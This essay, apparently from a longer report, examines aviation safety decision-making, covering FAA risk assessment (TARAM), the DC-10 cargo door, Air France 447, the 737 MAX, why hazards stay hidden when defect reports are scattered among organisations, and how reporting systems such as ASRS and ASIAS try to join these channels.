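Congress commissioned an independent review of TARAM, which the National Academies published as *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The review supported systematic risk assessment but found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in its own method. It also found that no explicit agreement required manufacturers or airlines to supply the data analysts needed, so an analyst could be waiting for information from the company whose product was under review.

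The reviewers' main technical concern was uncertainty. Some inputs rest on a few events or an engineer's opinion, but the handbook then in force did not explain how to express that uncertainty. The FAA's Seattle office sometimes changed one input at a time to see how the result changed, but analysts decided for themselves when to do this. The National Academies warned that ignoring the combined uncertainty of the inputs could mislead decision-makers.

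They also asked the FAA to consider treating common-cause failures numerically. In these failures, a single event disables several parts that are supposed to back each other up. The agency had relied on engineering judgement to assess them. An engineer who assumed the MD-11's two lugs would fail independently, for example, would multiply two small probabilities and get a misleadingly small result.

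The review made 13 recommendations, with deadlines of 6 to 18 months, according to the magazine FLYING. All of these deadlines had passed by mid-2024. The FAA released its draft handbook for comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) from MARPA, a trade association for makers of replacement aircraft parts.

The draft answers part of the criticism. It recommends that engineers repeat a calculation with high and low inputs, particularly when uncertainty is high, when the outcome would be severe, or when the result exceeds two-thirds of the guideline. It also tells them not to inflate their best estimate to allow for uncertainty, since this could falsely suggest danger and divert scarce staff. This advice is reasonable when an estimate rests on good data. But suppose an engineer's best guess for the conditional probability is 0.1% and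 the plausible range extends to 10%. The main result will be 0.006, and the review board will see 0.6 only if the engineer also runs and reports the high-input calculation.

### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972, American Airlines Flight 96, a DC-10, lost its rear cargo door over Windsor, Ontario. The air in the hold escaped, and the higher pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down, damaging control cables that ran to the tail. The crew landed in Detroit with impaired controls, and all 67 people aboard survived.

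The door opened outwards, so cabin pressure pushed against its latches instead of holding it shut. A baggage handler could force the outside handle closed when the latches had not fully engaged. The mechanism then bent, and the cockpit warning light went out as if the door were secure.

On 6 July 1972 the NTSB recommended making it physically impossible to close the handle unless the locking pins were in place, and adding vents between the cabin and the hold so that losing a door would not break the floor. In the terms of the later formula, better locks reduce how often doors open, and vents reduce the chance that an open door destroys the aircraft.

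The FAA ordered neither. Its regional office had been preparing a directive, but the agency's administrator, John Shaffer, and the head of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division, Jackson McGowen, agreed by telephone that the company would correct the door through service bulletins, without a binding order. The arrangement became known as the "gentlemen's agreement". McDonnell Douglas sent airlines instructions for improving the locking mechanism and for fitting a window through which a handler could check a locking pin, but these changes did not protect the floor.

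Dan Applegate, a senior engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage, predicted in a memorandum dated 27 June 1972 that more doors would open over the following 20 years and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers shared some of his concern but decided not to press McDonnell Douglas, partly because they feared Convair would have to pay for the changes. His prediction therefore reached neither the manufacturer nor the regulator.

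On 3 March 1974, Turkish Airlines Flight 981 lost its rear cargo door soon after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the control cables failed, and the crash killed all 346 people aboard. The FAA made the door modifications mandatory within days. In 1975 it ordered changes to protect the floors of wide-body aircraft against sudden decompression.

It is less certain that a directive in 1972 would have saved Flight 981. McDonnell Douglas's records showed that the aircraft had received the modifications before delivery, but investigators found a support plate for the locking mechanism missing. A mechanic can sign for unfinished work under a binding order as easily as under a bulletin. But an order would have given the FAA a reason to check compliance and made the missing plate a legal violation. An order to fit vents would have offered more protection, because the aircraft might then have survived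 a badly fitted lock.

### The airspeed probes of Air France 447

The Airbus A330 measures its airspeed with three pitot probes, small tubes that sense the pressure of oncoming air. Ice crystals can block all three at once. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnects, and the crew must hold a suitable nose angle and engine power until they return.

European certification rules classify a failure by its likely effect. A "major" failure significantly reduces safety margins or increases the crew's workload. A "catastrophic" failure would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. The rules allow a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in a billion for a catastrophic one. Airbus and EASA classed the loss of airspeed readings from iced probes as major because they expected a trained crew to control the aircraft until the ice cleared.

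The classification did not change as incidents increased. BTW Media, a technology news site, counts nine such events on Air France A330s and A340s between May 2008 and March 2009. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, EASA looked into probe icing and recognised its severity, but decided not to require new probes. Airbus had already issued a bulletin offering airlines a newer probe. Air France decided to fit it, and had modified its first aircraft just before the accident.

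Airbus may also have had an incomplete count of icing events. Shortly after the crash, Aviation Week wrote that airlines had to report serious events to the authorities but not to the manufacturer, and suggested that this might have contributed to Airbus's view that the probes did not need replacing. More reports would have shown that icing was more common than Airbus thought, but EASA would have issued an order only if it had also changed its view of what a crew could handle.

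Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when its probes iced over. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the co-pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. *The Pilots, the Probes, and the AF447 Verdict*, a commentary on the aviation safety site Fear of Landing, notes that the crew never understood that all three airspeed sources were wrong. French investigators found that the co-pilots had practised responding to stall warnings only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude. So the airline had barely prepared them for the response on which the classification as major depended.

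In August 2009, about three months after the crash, EASA ordered operators to replace the type of pitot tube fitted to the accident aircraft. According to its statement on the investigators' final report, EASA also updated its technical standards for pitot tubes and proposed new certification rules for icing.

In April 2023 a Paris court cleared Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. It found some "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but they appealed the acquittal.

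After an eight-week second trial in late 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), she added that the companies could have avoided the disaster if each had "fully grasped the seriousness of the failure".

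The verdict is not final. Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and Air France also said it would appeal. In Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*, a lawyer for the families could not rule out another full trial. The case concerned the criminal liability of two companies, so the verdict does not establish that EASA should have ordered new probes before the accident. But the judge's reasoning directly challenges the practice of assessing an equipment failure on the assumption that pilots will respond well.

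### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA issued an order within days of the first 737 MAX crash, but the order left out information that pilots needed. The aircraft had an automatic system, MCAS, that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In the original design, MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so a false reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

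A warning was supposed to appear on the pilots' displays when the two sensors disagreed. In 2017, a few months after deliveries began, Boeing's engineers discovered that it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional angle-of-attack indicator. A company review concluded that the missing warning did not affect safety. Boeing planned to fix the problem in a later software update and did not tell the FAA or airlines about it until after the first crash. *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), a memorandum on Boeing's factories from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites a House committee's description of a "culture of concealment" at the company.

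Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Maintenance workers had fitted a miscalibrated sensor, and MCAS had already activated on the aircraft's previous flight. Indonesian investigators concluded that the crew of that earlier flight could not report the sensor mismatch because they had no disagreement warning. With such a report, mechanics might have found the faulty sensor. Boeing had treated the warning as extra information for pilots and seems to have underestimated its value in maintenance.

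On 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that made the substance of that advice mandatory and gave airlines three days to revise their flight manuals. Pilots learned that the aircraft might repeatedly push its nose down and that they should use an existing procedure to stop it. But neither document named MCAS, the system that Boeing identified and described in a message to airlines on 10 November.

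In early December, FAA engineers completed a TARAM assessment. The Columbian reports that it projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's 30- to 40-year life if the design was not corrected. That averages one crash every two to three years, but the near-term risk was lower because airlines had received only a small part of the eventual fleet.

The estimate also relied on an optimistic assumption about pilots. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Transportation Committee, said it assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. If it had assumed 90 and everything else had stayed the same, the projection would have been ten times as high. The National Academies later found that TARAM had no apparent way to properly assess how reliably crews perform in different situations.

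The assessment was an internal document for the FAA officials deciding what to do about the design. Airlines and pilots did not receive it, and the public first saw it when DeFazio's committee released it in December 2019. It is unclear how far up the agency the assessment went at the time. The National Academies stressed that the FAA's administrator and senior staff must know of and understand such results for large aircraft.

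The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, relying on the November directive to prepare crews. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading activated MCAS, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after many other regulators had done so, and kept it grounded until November 2020.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Manufacturers of large passenger aircraft must now tell the FAA about systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, including how those systems can fail, a requirement that would cover MCAS. The law also requires manufacturers to run formal safety management systems, protects employees who report problems, and gives the FAA more control over company staff who do certification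 work on its behalf.

The duty to disclose still depends partly on how severe the manufacturer judges a failure to be. Besides disclosing those automatic systems, a company must report failures that it expects, or has concluded, would be hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing had concluded that the missing warning was neither, so this part of the law would probably not have required it to tell the FAA in 2017.

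### The case for restraint

Despite these cases, the FAA has reasons not to turn every serious manufacturer's bulletin into an order. The directive on the 787's altitude control panel could cost airlines up to about $66 million if all 163 aircraft needed the most expensive work. Grounding is also expensive, as FedEx found when its MD-11s were out of service for six months. Airlines have limited mechanics and spare parts, so an order about a minor fault can delay work on a more dangerous one. In its handbook, the FAA therefore tells officials to consider normal maintenance intervals and parts supply when deciding how quickly airlines can reasonably act.

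Mandatory work can also introduce new faults. Mechanics may damage a sound part while opening up a structure to inspect another, and a replacement part may have its own weakness. In 2001, after problems that included suspected icing, French regulators ordered A330 operators to replace an earlier model of airspeed probe. One of the two models they approved as replacements later iced over on Flight 447. If a regulator acts before it understands a failure, it can make an entire fleet adopt the wrong solution.

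Regulators can act quickly once they accept that a danger is serious, as they did in the overnight recall of Airbus A320 software in November 2025. Cases are harder when a manufacturer says the consequences will be minor and nobody has tested the claim. The arguments about cost and new errors apply mainly to replacing parts and grounding aircraft, and are much weaker against a one-time inspection with a duty to report the results.

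For the MD-11, such an order in 2008 could have required mechanics to look for displaced races and measure any damage to the lugs, even on aircraft whose bearings seemed sound. The inspections might have found little because the fleet was younger then, but they would have given the FAA its own evidence about whether a broken bearing could damage the lugs. By then, Boeing had already seen one bent lug and one cracked lug.

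## Why does dividing reports among several recipients hide a hazard?

By February 2009, mechanics had found at least six failed bearings in MD-11 engine mounts. Boeing knew of five, and the FAA knew of perhaps three. UPS knew of one on its own aircraft and another that Boeing had described in its 2008 letter. Three of the failures had also damaged lugs, but each airline that found a damaged lug knew only about its own.

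Four problems kept these pieces of information apart. Each recipient got only a few of the reports, and details were lost as people passed the reports on. Each organisation relied on another's judgement of the danger, and those who could have acted often had little reason to. Fixing one problem may not fix the others. For example, a shared database would give the FAA more reports but would not correct a mistaken belief that broken bearings are harmless.

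The British sociologist Barry Turner was among the first to study how organisations miss warnings already available to them. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared the public inquiries into three disasters, including the 1966 slide of a colliery waste tip onto the Welsh village of Aberfan. Turner found that the disasters shared several features, including rigid beliefs within institutions and neglect of complaints from outsiders. At Aberfan, local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger years before the tip buried the village school.

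Turner also described "decoy" problems, which draw attention away from the real danger. The MD-11's bearing may have been one. Engineers could see it had broken, they knew the grease groove was weak, and Boeing had a better part, so it was easy to treat the matter as solved without asking what had happened to the lugs.

In later work Turner reviewed 84 British accident inquiries and called the period before a disaster its incubation. During this time, events that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard build up without changing those beliefs. *Disaster Incubation*, an essay on Turner's work, points out that people may know about such factors and still neglect them. Turner's definition of a disaster, given in *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Portuguese slides on the 1997 edition of his book, includes the collapse of precautions that people had accepted as adequate. The existing inspections,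 which Boeing gave assurance were sufficient, were such a precaution.

Turner called scattered knowledge "variable disjunction of information", meaning that the parties handling a problem cannot all get the same information, so they form different pictures of it. According to *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*, an article by his widow in Management Issues, he expected this where a problem has vague goals and no established routine for solving it. Comparing the defect reports held by Boeing with those held by the FAA was such a problem because no rule assigned the task to anyone.

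### How long a recipient waits for enough reports

A simple model shows how much delay scattered reports can cause. Suppose a fault occurs r times a year on average, each case has a probability p of reaching a particular recipient, and the recipient acts once it has k reports. It will receive p × r reports a year, so the average gap between them is 1/(p × r) years. Waiting for k reports means waiting through k gaps:

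**Expected wait in years = k / (p × r)**

The ten known bearing failures between July 2002 and December 2022 average about one every two years, so r is roughly 0.5 per year. Boeing received seven of the ten reports (p = 0.7) and the FAA received four (p = 0.4). The threshold of five reports is invented, but it fits the FAA's testimony that four reports spread over years did not demonstrate a trend.

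| Who receives the reports | Share received (p) | Expected wait for the fifth report | Chance of five reports within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recipient with every report | 100% | 10 years | 97% |
| A recipient with Boeing's share | 70% | 14 years | 83% |
| A recipient with the FAA's share | 40% | 25 years | 37% |

The last column uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of events in a period, assuming they happen independently and at a steady rate. A recipient with the FAA's share would expect to wait 25 years, slightly longer than the 23 years between the first known bearing failure and the crash.

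Dividing reports among several recipients does less harm when each recipient needs fewer reports to act. If one report is enough, the expected wait is two years when all reports are pooled and five years when the FAA receives only its share, so dividing them adds three years instead of fifteen. A regulator that investigates the first crack in a critical part therefore loses much less time to incomplete reporting than one that waits for a trend.

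The model assumes a constant rate, but four of Boeing's first five reports arrived within about 17 months. It also assumes that each failure has the same chance of being reported, whatever happened to the others, but reporting depends on each airline's habits. If an airline rarely reports to the FAA, the agency will miss most of the faults in that fleet and may misjudge which aircraft are affected as well as how many.

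The formula also counts only failures that somebody found, and the displaced races discovered after the crash suggest that others had gone unnoticed. An undiscovered failure delays the recipient's response just as an unreported one does.

### Why Boeing's seven reports were not enough

Boeing had received its fifth report by February 2009, less than seven years after the first and far sooner than the model predicts. Pooling the reports would hardly have helped, because the fifth known failure of any kind came to light in the same nine-month period.

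Boeing responded to these reports with a new bearing and two letters, but it did not treat the failures as a danger to flight. If an engineer is certain that a fault is harmless, no value of k will change the response. Similarly, if the conditional probability in the FAA's risk formula is set to zero, the calculated risk is zero no matter how many failures occur.

The FAA had more to gain from pooling the reports, because it was missing six of the ten. But its staff would have read those six alongside Boeing's conclusion that a broken bearing could not make the lug joint fail. To challenge that conclusion, they needed to know what the mechanics had seen as well as how often they had seen it.

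### How a cracked lug disappeared from the story

Boeing's repair engineers knew in September 2007 that a maintenance firm had found a cracked lug, but neither the company's safety case nor its letters to airlines included this finding.

Even careful people can lose a detail over several retellings. If each person who passes on a report has an 80% chance of including a particular fact, the fact has only a 33% chance of surviving five handovers. Real losses are less random, because people leave out what they consider unimportant. An engineer who believes that bearing failures cannot endanger the lugs may not mention a damaged lug to airlines. The airlines then lack the evidence that could have led them to correct the engineer's mistake, and they cannot tell that anything is missing.

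A single organisation can also lose details over time. Aviation Week reports that Boeing no longer has complete records of the seven failures it knew about.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a wider version of this problem "structural secrecy". She developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had warned that cold could affect the rubber O-rings sealing the joints. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). The company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C).

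Structural secrecy can arise without anyone hiding information, because specialists divide up the work, each group understands its own part best, and managers higher up receive shorter accounts of more problems. In NASA's pre-launch reviews, for example, engineers presented their findings to a series of boards, each further from the hardware. According to SuperSummary, a study guide to Vaughan's book, structural secrecy obstructed the flow of information and hindered NASA's decisions.

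Vaughan's explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* is only partly about missing facts. She describes managers who had the information and a warning before the launch but still decided to proceed. Over several years, engineers and managers had seen damaged O-rings on shuttles that returned safely, and had gradually come to accept the damage, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. According to a passage quoted in Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*, structural secrecy and production pressure sustained this shared outlook. People outside the group received accounts that already contained the group's interpretation, so they were poorly placed to challenge it.

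Boeing's letters put airlines in a similar position, because they gave Boeing's interpretation but did not mention the lug damage that might have cast doubt on it. However, Challenger's engineers objected strongly the night before launch, and nobody has described a comparable dispute inside Boeing over the bearing.

### An experiment with three candidates

Boeing, the FAA and the airlines might have recognised the danger if their engineers had sat down together. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested a simplified version of this situation by giving group members different facts and asking them to reach a joint decision.

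Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked 228 university students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. They wrote 16 facts about each candidate and had other students rate how desirable and important such facts were. Candidate A had eight positive, four neutral and four negative facts, while B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. A was therefore the best choice for anyone who knew all the facts.

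The students met in groups of four. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read only two of A's eight good points but all four of the bad ones. The researchers also divided the rival candidates' bad points among the members, so that B, or in some groups both B and C, looked better than they were. Between them, the four members still had every fact about every candidate. The students knew that others in their group might have information they lacked.

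Of the 18 groups whose members had all the facts, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups whose facts were divided among members. Where the researchers had arranged the facts to make B look best to everyone, discussion strengthened that wrong impression, and support for B rose from 61% of individuals beforehand to 75% afterwards.

Stasser and Titus offered two explanations. First, a fact that four people know has four chances of coming up. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four will come up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to one. Second, people tend to remember and mention facts that support the choice they already favour. After the discussions, students in the groups with divided facts could recall more good points about the winning candidate but had learned little about the candidate's bad points.

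Groups did no better when two members received facts favouring B and two received facts favouring C. The researchers had expected disagreement in these groups to prompt a fuller discussion. The seven of these groups that chose A each had at least two members who preferred A from the start.

Later researchers called this kind of task a hidden profile. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of such tasks in a 2012 meta-analysis. They found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

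*‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the meta-analysis, the quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of unique facts the group brought out and 0.25 with the share of the discussion devoted to those facts. Squaring these figures shows that the two measures are associated with about 31% and 6% of the variation in decision quality. Bringing out each unique fact therefore matters much more than discussing it at length.

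These experiments are an imperfect guide to aviation. The students were choosing an imaginary president and had little at stake. Aerospace engineers also have written records, specialist training and months to investigate. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, warns that laboratory groups usually receive more information than real groups do, so the results may not generalise. But the students were in the same room and knew that their information might differ. The airlines that found broken MD-11 bearings did not know about one another's findings, so they had less chance to combine the facts.

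### Relying on someone else's conclusion

Groups can also make worse decisions when they hear conclusions before evidence. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40% of groups that discussed the facts about their options before stating preferences found the best answer, compared with 7% of groups that exchanged preferences first. In a related experiment, 61% of people solved the problem when they were told nothing about others' preferences, compared with 28% when they were told. The preferences were invented, and knowing them made people less likely to solve the problem even when one of them favoured the right answer.

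Boeing's service letters resembled the version in which preferences come first, because Boeing gave airlines its judgement with only some of the facts behind it. An airline engineer could still have asked for the rest, but already had a confident answer from the company that held the drawings and stress calculations.

The repair station relied on UPS, UPS and the FAA relied on Boeing, and Boeing relied on analysis from the aircraft's original development.

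Inherited analysis can seem more certain than it is. In AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976*, Teresa Konopka recalls working on a new version of a Boeing aircraft. The original designers had placed two air data sensors far enough apart that a single bird should not hit both. Several colleagues were ready to keep the same distance, but Konopka checked the sizes of birds that had struck aircraft in recent years and found that the gap was too small. A senior engineer agreed to increase it. The old calculation may have been sound originally, but someone had to check newer evidence to find that it no longer held.

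Reliance also makes a single opinion look like several. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes how group members repeat shared arguments more often than unshared ones, and how people judging the arguments fail to correct for the repetition. Similarly, an FAA official might be reassured that airlines had read Boeing's letters and raised no concern, while an airline might be reassured by the FAA's silence, and both would be counting Boeing's original judgement twice.

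Adding recipients does little good unless some of them examine the evidence themselves. Suppose three organisations each have an 80% chance of noticing that a safety analysis is wrong. If they check it independently, the chance that all three miss the mistake is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The chance rises to 20% if two of them accept the first one's answer.

Independent checks are expensive, however, and an airline cannot repeat every stress calculation for every part. Relying on the manufacturer is normally sensible because it knows more. The danger is greatest when the manufacturer's judgement rests on an untested assumption and the people relying on that judgement do not know the assumption is untested.

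Bringing all the evidence together does not fully solve the problem either. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of groups would choose wrongly even after exchanging every fact, because people judge new evidence by whether it supports what they already think. Staff within a single company, Boeing, had a similar difficulty. They knew about bent, cracked and deformed lugs but interpreted the damage as consistent with a safe joint.

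### When the party that can act has no reason to

Sometimes a person or company understands the danger but lacks the authority to pursue it or has nothing to gain by doing so. A mechanic who finds a broken bearing race has no say over other aircraft, and an airline that has its repaired aircraft back has little reason to spend time on other airlines' fleets.

An airline that investigates a hazard pays the full cost but shares the benefit with other airlines. For example, testing a broken part might cost an airline $1 million, and the results might be worth $5 million in avoided risk across all the airlines that use that type of part. If the airline flies a tenth of the affected aircraft, it would get only $500,000 of that benefit. It would lose money by doing the test, even though the airlines as a group would gain $4 million.

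A manufacturer has the strongest reason to look across the whole fleet, but calling a fault unsafe can lead to expensive orders, angry customers and lawsuits. Fear of the cost was one reason Convair's managers did not pass on the warning about the DC-10 cargo door. No evidence released so far shows that cost influenced Boeing's 2007 judgement about the MD-11. Engineers who believed the lugs were safe would also have had no reason to recommend more than they did.

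In Vaughan's "culture of production", SuperSummary explains, NASA's engineers and managers alike regarded compromises between cost, schedule and safety as normal. Vaughan found that production pressure was subtler than managers knowingly trading lives for money. People who see such compromises as normal don't feel tempted to break a rule, but they think delaying a launch or grounding a fleet needs special justification.

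Better incentives may not be enough. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave the members of each group the same goals and paid them for good decisions, but most groups still chose the worse option when the facts were divided among them. The participants had every reason to cooperate, so their failure must have come from how they remembered and discussed the information.

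### Is the warning obvious only in hindsight?

A sceptic could say that this account makes the MD-11 case look simpler than it was. After a crash, investigators can work backwards from the broken part to the few reports that mattered, but the officials who received those reports had to read them among thousands of others. People also tend to judge a decision by its outcome, which psychologists call outcome bias.

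Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the roughly 4,000 reports Boeing submits each year concern a dangerous fault, and that a screening method catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would catch 36 of the 40 dangerous faults and flag 198 harmless ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. If one of those 36 faults later caused a crash, the public would hear about that alarm but not about the 198 false ones.

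Research on disasters has the same weakness. Turner worked from inquiries into disasters, and *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) concludes from such research that most organisational disasters incubate for a long time while errors and warnings accumulate. But organisations that never have a disaster may accumulate errors and warnings too. Without comparing the two groups, researchers cannot tell how well accumulated warnings predict a disaster. The hidden-profile experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which candidate has the best profile before anyone discusses the candidates.

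Vaughan tried to avoid hindsight bias by reconstructing what NASA's staff knew and believed at each stage. She first looked for broken rules, as the presidential commission on the accident had, but she told Times Higher Education that the apparent violations turned out to be consistent with NASA's own rules. Her method requires explaining why sensible people thought they were doing their jobs properly, which is harder than blaming reckless managers.

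Boeing's handling of the MD-11 should therefore be judged by what it could have concluded in late 2007, without knowledge of the 2025 crash. Boeing knew of one bent lug and one cracked lug, each found with a broken race. According to its analysis, a broken race could not cause the lug joint to fail. The two cases did not prove the analysis wrong. For example, the lug might have cracked for another reason. But they gave Boeing a specific reason to test the analysis, and a lug failure could destroy the aircraft.

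UPS and the FAA are much harder to fault in this way for what they did before 2011, because neither knew about both damaged lugs. It is also unknown how many other reports looked just as worrying and turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds a year, it would be less reasonable to expect Boeing to investigate each one in depth.

### Would more sharing bury the recipients?

Pooling every report could make the problem worse if nobody has time to read them. The waiting-time formula can include this by adding q, the share of received reports that the recipient properly examines:

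**Expected wait in years = k / (p × q × r)**

Suppose the FAA receives 40% of bearing reports and examines all of them. If it needs five reports, it waits 25 years. If it instead receives every report but is so overloaded that it properly examines only 30%, it waits about 33 years. Sending every report to the FAA shortens the wait only if the agency properly examines more than 40% of them.

Stasser and Titus saw a hint of overload among the students who had all 48 facts. After their discussions, these students remembered fewer bad points about the candidate they had chosen, perhaps because the group had coped with so much information by focusing on whatever supported its favourite. Even so, 83% of those groups chose the best candidate, so overload harmed their decisions much less than missing facts harmed those of the other groups. Overload may do more harm at an agency with thousands of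 reports.

Recipients can share what they know without sending everything to everyone. Nicholson and colleagues mention an experiment in which groups exchanged more information and made better decisions when members knew who held which kind of knowledge. A Boeing engineer assessing a broken race needed only to know that the FAA held another report on the same part and to ask for it, without reading every defect report that airlines had sent to the agency.

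## How has aviation tried to join its reporting channels, and has it worked?

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, diverted to Dulles because of strong winds at nearby Washington National Airport. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 727-231*, a controller told the crew they were "cleared for a VOR/DME approach to runway 12", a procedure that uses radio beacons. The pilots thought this meant they could descend to 1,800 feet immediately. They were still over high ground, and the plane hit Mount Weather, 25 nautical miles (46 kilometres) west of Dulles, killing all 92 people aboard.

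The captain had seen a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet on his chart for a nearby segment of the approach. According to the NTSB's findings, republished by the FAA (2022), he decided the figure did not apply because the aircraft was not on that segment. He did not check with the controller. Another crew had questioned a similar clearance and received further instructions.

About six weeks before TWA Flight 514 crashed, a United Airlines crew made the same descent to 1,800 feet in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United learned of the event through its new anonymous reporting programme and warned its own pilots. The warning did not reach TWA's pilots. United had no established way to send it to them, and nobody had asked it to. The warning might have prevented the crash, because the captain of Flight 514 had already noticed the altitude that would have saved him. According to the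 NTSB's accident report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, several organisations had for years seen a problem with the phrase "cleared for the approach".

### From a pilot's report to an alert

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crash prompted calls for confidential reporting. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots and controllers were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Reports went to NASA, which has no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences.

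A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what happened, on a form with a detachable strip for the reporter's name and contact details. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its final report on the 2025 collision near Washington, describes what happens next. Specialists screen the account for hazards and alert the organisations concerned if anything is critical. Analysts then combine reports about the same event, remove details that could identify people, and code the record by type so that others can find it. The record goes into a public database with entries going back to 1988.

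If something in the account is unclear, an analyst can phone the reporter before NASA date-stamps the strip and posts it back. After that, NASA no longer knows who wrote the report. This protects the reporter, but an engineer who finds the record two years later cannot ask the reporter, for example, how long a crack was.

The alerts cover problems as different as an autopilot gyroscope failure on a Boeing 747 and ambiguous taxiway signs at a Louisiana airport, both listed among recent alerts in one issue of NASA's newsletter. NASA also holds monthly safety calls with other organisations and produces studies on request, but it cannot order an inspection or make anyone reply.

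Section 91.25 of 14 CFR bars the FAA from using a report made to NASA in enforcement, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.

The FAA may still learn of the same mistake from another source, such as radar records, and open a case. The pilot can then use the returned strip to prove that they reported it. If they filed the report within ten days, the FAA may record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not apply if the violation was deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or showed a lack of competence. It also does not apply if the pilot had a previous violation within five years.

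### Who contributes, who can search and who must act

ASRS gave airlines a way to pass warnings to one another, which United had lacked in 1974, but it works only if somebody at the other airline reads the alert or searches the database. Airlines and regulators have since added systems that collect far more information, usually with tighter limits on who may see it.

| System | Who contributes | Who can search it | Who must act on it |
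|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone working in aviation | The public, once NASA has removed identities | Nobody |
| Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) | An airline's pilots and, in many airlines, other staff | The airline; the pooled US programme receives the data too | The airline, guided by a committee that includes the FAA and the union |
| Flight data monitoring | An airline's aircraft, through their recorders | The airline; the pooled US programme receives the data too | The airline |
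| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) | Airlines and other members, plus FAA data | Members, in summary form only | Nobody, unless a member or the FAA takes up a finding |
| European Central Repository | National authorities and EASA | Aviation authorities and investigators; companies can request limited extracts | The company that reported the event, supervised by its authority |
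| Safety management system under the FAA's 2024 rule | A manufacturer's staff and its own records | The manufacturer, with FAA oversight | The manufacturer |

In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots report their own mistakes to their employer. Representatives of the airline, the union and the FAA review each report together and normally agree on a remedy such as retraining. Flight data monitoring adds events that nobody reported, because the airline's analysts can search recordings from thousands of routine flights for steep descents or collision warnings.

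ASIAS, which the FAA launched in 2007, pools both kinds of information. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit contractor, removes identities from the data, combines it with radar and weather records, and gives members dashboards for comparing themselves with the industry. Membership grew from 42 organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines, according to the NTSB.

Airlines contribute partly because neither competitors nor the FAA can use the pooled data against them. The same confidentiality limits what members can learn. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier in the American Airlines group, told investigators that data took three to six months to appear on its dashboards. ASIAS also does not evaluate individual events, so it is better suited to detecting a rise in unstable landings across many airlines than to identifying one cracked lug as a sign of a design fault.

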